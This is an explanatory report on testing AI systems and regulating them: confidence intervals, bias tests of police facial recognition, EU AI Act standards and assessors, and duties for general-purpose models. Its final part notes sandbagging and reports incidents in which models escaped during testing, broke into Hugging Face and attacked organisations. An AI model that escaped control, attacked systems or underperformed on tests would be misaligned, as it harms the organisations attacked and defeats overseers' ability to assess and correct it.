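The proportion of patients who have the disease also affects what share of the software's flags are correct. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a test with 200 patients who have cancer and 800 who don't, about 82% of its flags would be correct. In a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, only about 15% would be correct.

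### How much a percentage proves

If the software finds 180 of 200 patients with cancer, its sensitivity in the test is 90%, but another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true sensitivity. The Wilson formula works well even for fairly small samples:

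(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of patients with cancer and z is 1.96. If the system detects cancer in 180 of 200 patients who have it, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. A cautious plan applies the pass mark to the lower end of the interval. With a pass mark of 85%, 180 correct results would just pass and 179 would fail.

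Suppose 20 of the 200 patients are under 50, and the software detects cancer in 18 of them. The sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The provider can truthfully report the same result for younger patients but can't claim to have shown equal performance. The software might miss 30% of their cancers, three times the overall rate in the test. Its sensitivity for younger patients could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than for the other 180.

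A significance test would find no difference here, but small tests often miss real differences. To support a claim of equal performance, the provider should set the largest tolerable difference beforehand and show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points and a sensitivity of 90%, it would need about 280 patients with cancer in each group. At a clinic where 1% of patients have cancer, that means scanning about 28,000 people per group. Hospitals may have to pool their data, and if they can't, the provider should say it doesn't know how well the software works for the smaller group.

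### The tests of police facial recognition

British police use facial recognition to compare faces from sources such as CCTV with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns photographs that score above a threshold, and trained staff review them. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version of Cognitec's software that police use.

The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It added about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the resulting database to measure the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find the right person. It ran another 3,914 for volunteers who weren't in the database to measure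 the false-positive rate, which is the share of those searches that still return someone.

| Score threshold | Hit rate, everyone | Hit rate, white people | Hit rate, Black people | False positives, everyone | False positives, white women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
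| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80 the hit rates are almost equal, but a search for a Black woman is about 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the software finds fewer Black people than white people. The threshold that looks fairest therefore depends on the measure, with hit rates favouring 0.80 and false positives favouring 0.90. On these photographs 0.85 looks like the best compromise, although the test was too small to show whether the remaining difference in false positives was real.

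A false match harms a person in the database, who could become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory also reweighted its results to reflect arrest figures, in which Black women make up about 1% of the total. At a threshold of 0.70, they were still 9% of the people the software wrongly returned as the best match.

The figure of 9.9% for Black women is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 5% to 15%. It comes from about 590 searches but only 60 women, and photographs of the same woman aren't independent tests. Treating them as independent would make the interval about half as wide. A hospital that tests several scans from each patient also has to account for this lack of independence.

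### What the police did with the results

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about losing leads.

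This fall counts wrong matches as well as right ones, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. Some of the lost matches were probably correct, since faces in blurred CCTV images tend to score lower than those in the laboratory's clear photographs. The police knew that the higher threshold reduced bias, but they didn't know how many correct matches it removed. They could have estimated this by checking a sample of the removed matches.

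The Home Office published the results in December 2025 but refused to reveal the current threshold. Its *Summary* (2025) states that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates differ greatly between demographic groups. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

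The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff check every match. As the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges*, such checks don't show whether the software is biased. The checks also aren't always thorough. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know they had to find other evidence before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which draws on the same inspection, there were 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

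### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that the software made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Idemia's threshold scale isn't comparable with Cognitec's. Outside that range, results again differed between groups. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the hit rate was 95% for Black men and 90% for Black women.

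This is a much better result than Cognitec's on the same photographs, but it doesn't prove that the software is free of errors or bias. The laboratory identified the error-free range from the scores in this test, so the range needs to be confirmed on new photographs. The sample could also have missed people who are prone to false matches. If 5% of Black women were prone to them, a test with 60 Black women would still have about a 5% chance of including none who were.

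The police database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. As a rough guide, a false-positive rate of 0.01% in the test would become about 1% in the full database. But a test with 3,914 searches would probably not detect a rate as low as 0.01%.

The Home Office plans to base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and monitor the results in use. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The announcement says forces can start using the software in 2027 and proposes a law requiring independent bias tests of police technology. To be useful, the law should require tests at the settings police will use, and publication of those settings.

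### A later test of live cameras

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of the kind of system at issue in *Bridges*. The test used video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks. The rate varied from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups.

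The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. However, the test produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, none of them white. One Black woman apparently triggered a false alert on about half of her walks. The sample was too small to show a difference between groups, so the result is weaker evidence of equity than a large sample showing that any difference is small.

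At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant, and the verdict depended on the length of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000. For Black women, the laboratory expected about 2.7 in 1,000 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, but only 0.27 in 1,000 with 1,800. It therefore judged the software equitable with the shorter list but not with the longer one. A police force can invalidate a favourable test by adding names to its watchlist, even if the software does not change.

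### How good results become misleading

Test scores can be misleadingly high when information leaks between training and test data. If developers divide medical scans at random, one patient's scans may end up in both sets, and the software can then do well by recognising that patient's anatomy. A hospital's name printed on the image can also reveal the likely diagnosis if that hospital treats mostly cancer patients. The usual sign of leakage is a very high score that falls sharply on scans from another hospital or a later year. Developers can prevent much of this by keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set and testing on scans taken after training ended.

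A published test result may not apply to a deployer whose inputs differ from those in the test. The laboratory's photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Inspectors found that police had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces, which made matches less reliable. Before relying on a published result, a deployer should compare its own inputs with those in the test, including image quality and the ages of the people shown. It should then run a small test, because software can fail on differences that the comparison missed.

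Software that never changes can still become less accurate after release if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. An early sign of this drift is a change in the share of scans it flags for possible cancer, say from 6% to 9%. The share may also rise because more patients have cancer, so the hospital has to compare the flags with confirmed diagnoses.

Missed cancers are harder to find because doctors don't usually investigate patients with clear results. In the clinic described above, the higher threshold leaves 10 missed cancers among 9,415 unflagged scans. Rereading 500 of these scans at random would find, on average, about 0.5 cancers. Checking cancer records a year later would find more, but by then the software may have been missing cancers for months.

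A test result applies only to the version tested. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias, which may be true, but the laboratory's test of 5.5 can't confirm it. An update can also change the scale of the scores, so the old threshold no longer has the same effect.

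After an update, testers should compare results patient by patient, because two versions could each find 180 of 200 cancers even if the new one misses 12 that the old one found. Testers also need new cases periodically, because a developer that keeps choosing the version that does best on the same scans gradually fits its software to those scans. An FDA change plan can specify these checks before the developer makes the update.

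### Systems built on language models

A hospital that uses a large language model to sort referral letters has further sources of variation, including the prompt (the instructions it gives the model). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues found that changing only formatting details, such as spacing and punctuation, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but testers can easily repeat the experiment by trying several equivalent prompts.

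The same prompt can also produce different answers. Many models choose words partly at random, and turning this off doesn't always make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the computer rounds its calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer.

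Suppliers can also replace a model without changing the product's name. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The model had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so the test showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. Including numbers that weren't prime would have revealed this.

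A hospital should test the exact model version, prompt and settings it will use, and keep a record of them. It should run each letter several times and report how often the answer changes, since two runs can both be 90% accurate but get different patients' letters wrong. Running 200 letters five times still tests only 200 letters, so the confidence interval for accuracy across patients should reflect 200 cases, not 1,000. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing the model, with enough time for the hospital to repeat the test.

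## Proving that the tests are good enough: technical standards and outside assessors

The AI Act rarely specifies how much testing is enough, so a provider can test a system carefully and still not know whether an authority will accept the tests. Following an approved technical standard removes some of that doubt. The EU approved its first standard for the Act in October 2026, but it doesn't cover accuracy or bias. For some systems, an outside assessor must also examine the evidence before sale, though most of the systems listed in Annex III will never need one.

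### How a standard gains legal force

The European Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and updated the request in June 2025.

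The national bodies appoint experts, who write the drafts in working groups. The European Commission has no vote. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered as observers. These observers explain the Act to the experts and warn them about problems. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

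Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment through their national members, which also vote on it. The first draft to reach this stage, prEN 18286, was open for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The Commission then checks the final text against its checklist. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. A clause telling providers to use "suitable" fairness metrics would probably fail, since two providers could follow it and measure different things. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

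### How far the presumption reaches

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that doubts such a provider has to show what is wrong, whereas a provider that devised its own method has to show that the method works.

The presumption begins only when the standard is cited, so a firm that has followed a draft for two years gets no benefit until then. It also applies only to the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission points out in its 2025 request. Because the presumption concerns only the AI Act, a court hearing a rejected applicant's indirect discrimination claim against the Paris employer doesn't have to accept that a tool built to a European standard treats women fairly.

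Article 42 adds a presumption of compliance that doesn't depend on a technical standard. If a provider trains and tests a system on data that reflect the specific setting where customers will use it, authorities presume that the system meets Article 10's requirement that the data suit that setting. A firm that trained and tested a hiring system on job applications to Paris offices could rely on this presumption for office jobs in Paris, but it would still have to examine the data for bias.

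Companies normally buy standards from national bodies. But in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose these standards once it has cited them, so a small provider or an applicant's lawyer can ask the Commission for the text.

### Two missed deadlines and the first standard

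CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes their response that October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group can write faster, but everyone else, including consumer groups and trade unions, sees the text after the group has made most of the decisions.

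EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October.

EN 18286 covers the written procedures that Article 17 requires. A presentation for customers of BSI, Britain's national standards body, divides the standard into two layers (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, *EN 18286*, 2026). The organisational layer includes leadership, staff competence and record-keeping. The product layer covers each AI system from design to retirement, including testing, data handling, monitoring and incident reports. The provider has to keep evidence for each system.

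In most quality standards, quality means satisfying customers and other interested parties. EN 18286 defines it as meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. The difference matters for the CV-ranking tool because its customers are employers, who may be satisfied with a ranking that treats applicants unfairly.

However, the standard sets no threshold for accuracy or bias. The CV firm would need a procedure for choosing a pass mark, approving it and dealing with a failed test. A firm that required an impact ratio of 0.9 and one that required only 0.6 could both have such a procedure. A tester who follows the standard still won't know what result is good enough, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that the standard "changes everything".

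More of the answer should come from the other standards, which CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | AI Act article | Stage on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Data governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | Separate draft | 10 | In development |
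| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Separate draft | 43 | In development |

Outsiders can't easily follow the drafts in detail. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that unfinished projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body.

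EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of public comment to citation. At that pace, a draft standard would have to open for comment by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems start. Even then, providers would have no time to apply it first. The faster procedure may save some months, but a provider launching a product in early 2028 should plan its own test methods now.

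### What the Commission can do about delays

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable period.

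Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. The Digital Omnibus has since increased the pressure on the Commission. According to its preamble, the Commission should make sure that supporting measures are in place "in due time". Guidance is the quickest option, but following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

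Providers need common test methods before they test. A short Commission specification on how to measure and report accuracy and bias, without a pass mark for each product, would meet much of that need. The Commission has reason to wait for JTC 21's standards, because the committee has spent years on the drafts and its members know more about testing AI products than most officials do. But the Commission would have to repeal the specification once it cited a standard on the same subject, so the committee's work wouldn't be wasted.

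### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and BSI

Some providers already have a certificate under **ISO/IEC 42001**, an international standard from December 2023 on how an organisation manages AI. The Commission decided that this standard is unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a firm with good insurance against discrimination lawsuits might rate a biased hiring system as a small risk to its business, even though the system could unfairly deny applicants jobs.

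ISO/IEC 42001 also lets organisations choose from a list of controls, which a harmonised standard cannot do, as adamleonsmith explains. Getting certified is still useful preparation. Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps heavily with EN 18286 on management and planning, but has no equivalent requirements for reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

The best-known American equivalent is the **AI Risk Management Framework**, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" part covers evaluating bias, recording the results, and involving assessors who didn't build the system. NIST sets no pass marks and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

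The framework is voluntary, but state law can give it some legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act would have let companies use compliance with the framework, or with ISO/IEC 42001, as part of a defence. The Texas AI law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

In Great Britain, the government can designate standards under product-safety law, including the rules for medical devices, and products that meet those standards are presumed to comply with the law. No AI statute covers recruitment software, so standards cannot give it a similar presumption. BSI publishes British editions of international standards and writes its own, such as BS 30440, a 2023 framework for validating AI used in healthcare. A hospital can require a supplier to follow it by putting it in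 the contract. BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts help write the EU's standards.

BSI also sells training, certification and AI testing, and its customers should check its account of the law. The presentation by Naderi and colleagues wrongly states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. The duty to have a system assessed falls on providers, and most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. The presentation also describes certification to EN 18286 as a possible route to the presumption, though the presumption comes from following the standard. A certificate is useful evidence that a provider has followed it, but the Act doesn't require one.

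| Document | What it covers | Effect in the EU | Effect in Great Britain | Effect in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Presumption for Article 17, which applies from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No presumption | Voluntary | Voluntary; may support a defence in Texas |
| NIST framework | Finding, measuring and managing risks | No presumption | Voluntary | Voluntary; Texas law names its generative AI profile |
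| BS 30440 | Validation of healthcare AI | No presumption | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including recruitment. The CV firm will check that its quality management meets Article 17, compare the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it developed the tool as the file describes. It will then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. Nobody outside the firm has to see the test results before the sale. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas without a new statute, but it must consider whether there are enough assessors.

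**Biometric systems**, such as live facial recognition, have a stricter rule. Providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover the requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products. Only the quality-management standard has been cited so far, so no provider could yet assess its own biometric systems. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

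A notified body audits the provider's quality management and examines the technical file. It can obtain the training and test data and ask for more evidence. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. These powers partly address the objection that providers choose convenient tests, since a notified body could, for example, test facial recognition on blurred images if the provider had used only sharp ones. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a product, and can be renewed after a new assessment.

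**AI in regulated products** follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, even if the system also appears in Annex III. The notified body that examines the lung-cancer software under medical-device law will also check it against the AI Act. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they will need to follow standards for the AI requirements too. If those standards are late, a toy maker could have to pay for an outside assessment that it would normally avoid.

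**Some systems built on general-purpose models** come under the exclusive supervision of the AI Office. With exceptions for some sectors, this applies when the same company or group developed both the system and the model. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. The Commission will then be supervising a product it approved. This should give it a good understanding of the system, but may also make officials reluctant to admit that they missed a fault.

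### The supply of notified bodies

A notified body for medical devices doesn't automatically have that status under the AI Act. It needs a designation that specifies the kinds of AI it can assess. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for this, covering the type of product, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology. The Commission lists notified bodies in NANDO, a public database. Before signing a contract, a provider should check there that the body's designation covers its system.

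The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but member states were slow to set up the procedures. The amendments should speed up designation by letting an organisation apply once under both the AI Act and a product-safety law, where the product-safety law provides for this.

They also let existing notified bodies for products assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. A medical-device company that waits until spring 2028 will need a body with a full AI Act designation, and many of its competitors may be looking for one at the same time.

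### Independent auditors in New York and the UK

Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. It can't help design the systems it assesses or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The provider pays the notified body's fees, which gives the body a reason to be lenient, but a national authority can restrict or withdraw the body's designation if it does poor work.

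New York City's bias auditors must be independent too, but they need no qualification or licence, so they have no official status that could be withdrawn. The city partly makes up for this by prescribing the calculation, so two auditors with the same data should get the same impact ratios unless they make different choices about small groups.

Employers can also influence the result by choosing which data to supply. An employer that dislikes one result could hire a second auditor, supply data from a different period and publish the newer audit. An applicant reading the summary wouldn't know that the earlier audit existed.

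The UK has a large market in AI "assurance", which includes testing, auditing and certification. In 2024 the government counted 524 companies that supplied it. They don't need a licence to offer a bias audit of recruitment software, and no general law defines what such an audit must contain. In 2025 the government chose to develop the profession through voluntary measures, starting with a code of ethics.

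Companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can seek accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks their competence. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets out what these companies should be able to do. But the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a London employer that wants to know whether its CV-screening tool overlooks qualified women should ask the assessor whether it ran the tool on real applications or only read the vendor's documents.

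| Assessor | Who approves the assessor? | Is independence a legal requirement? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | National authority | Yes | Designation rules in force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York City bias auditor | Nobody | Yes | In force |
| UK assurance company | Nobody, unless it seeks accreditation | No general requirement | Voluntary market |

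Licensing every auditor would raise prices, and a small employer may only need someone to calculate a few ratios correctly. The case for licensing is stronger where the auditor must use judgement, for example in deciding whether a test sample is representative. A cheap, lenient auditor can win business from a careful one, and the applicants who would notice the difference don't choose the auditor.

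### Private committees and fundamental rights

A European standard on bias could specify that providers compare the selection rates of all applicants, or only of qualified ones. In the earlier example with 1,500 applicants, Group B's ratio was 0.87 by the first measure and 0.74 by the second. The measure determines which kind of unfairness a provider has to look for, and JTC 21 may be the body that chooses it.

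In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. The group identified 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

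Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that the EU has previously used harmonised standards for matters such as machine safety and chemicals in toys, but never for fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that this "might appear as a new challenge" and said the standards would have to address it properly.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

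CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a finished draft through their national members. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, such as by running a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules keep working documents private.

The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominates, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two counts may classify consultants differently, but outsiders can't check because the survey results are on a members-only platform. Neither count measures influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, but the EU gives the trade union confederation an average of only €366,000 a year for all its work on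 standards, including AI.

Anjinho wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that draft standards have no legal effect until it cites them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

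On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman decided that there had been no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways to make the process more open, which her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasises.

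The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. It doesn't settle whether a technical committee should choose measures of fairness. The Commission's best argument is that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose engineers know how to write working tests. That is a good reason to keep those engineers on the committee, but not to keep their employers' names secret. If CEN and CENELEC published the affiliations and the reasons for contested choices, equality bodies and independent statisticians could challenge a poor bias metric before thousands of providers adopted it.

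## Evaluating general-purpose models

The standards for high-risk AI assume that a system has a purpose, such as ranking CVs, for which its provider can test it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, may be used to rank CVs, sort referral letters in a hospital and write software for a bank. Its developer can't foresee every use, let alone test them all.

Legislators also fear harms that don't depend on which product a customer builds with a model. A very capable model might help someone attack a power grid, or act in ways its developers can't stop. The AI Act calls these systemic risks. Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they are specific to the most capable models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". A flaw in one model can reach thousands of products, so the EU requires tests of the model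 itself.

### Which models carry the extra duties

The EU presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations, to train it. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

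The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training ends, so it gives regulators early warning. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they warned in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, but the July 2026 amendments left it at 10²⁵ floating-point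 operations.

### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the duties for recruitment software start. Providers of models already on the EU market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

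The Act doesn't specify the tests, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) provide much of the detail in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
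- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. One level for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer then tests the model, allows a margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. As with high-risk systems, the developer sets its own threshold for passing.

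These tests are meant to find the most harmful things a model can do. A model that refuses to write malicious code may write it once an attacker has removed its safeguards, so testers should, where appropriate, have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

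Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report containing all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help officials understand a test but are too few to check it. If the developer had scored 10% of the outputs wrongly, five samples would contain no errors about 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

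The Code also requires evaluations by qualified outsiders, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the developer must treat its own results as less certain.

Even when a developer appoints outside evaluators, they may not be able to do the job properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that these evaluators often get little access, information or time, and that the Code leaves the right level of access unclear. The Code does give at least 20 business days as a suitable time for most evaluations.

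### The Commission's powers and its first case

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

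The Commission first used these powers in August, when it asked leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

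The Commission sent both companies questions about the incidents in October and asked for more detail in November. Uuk describes what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor

Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the two companies' replies.

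The companies may have a legal defence. Both companies' models escaped during tests, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's "development", and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

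Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in the EU. If the exclusion covers every unreleased model, a developer would have no duty under Article 55 when it knows least about what the model can do.

### Voluntary testing in the UK

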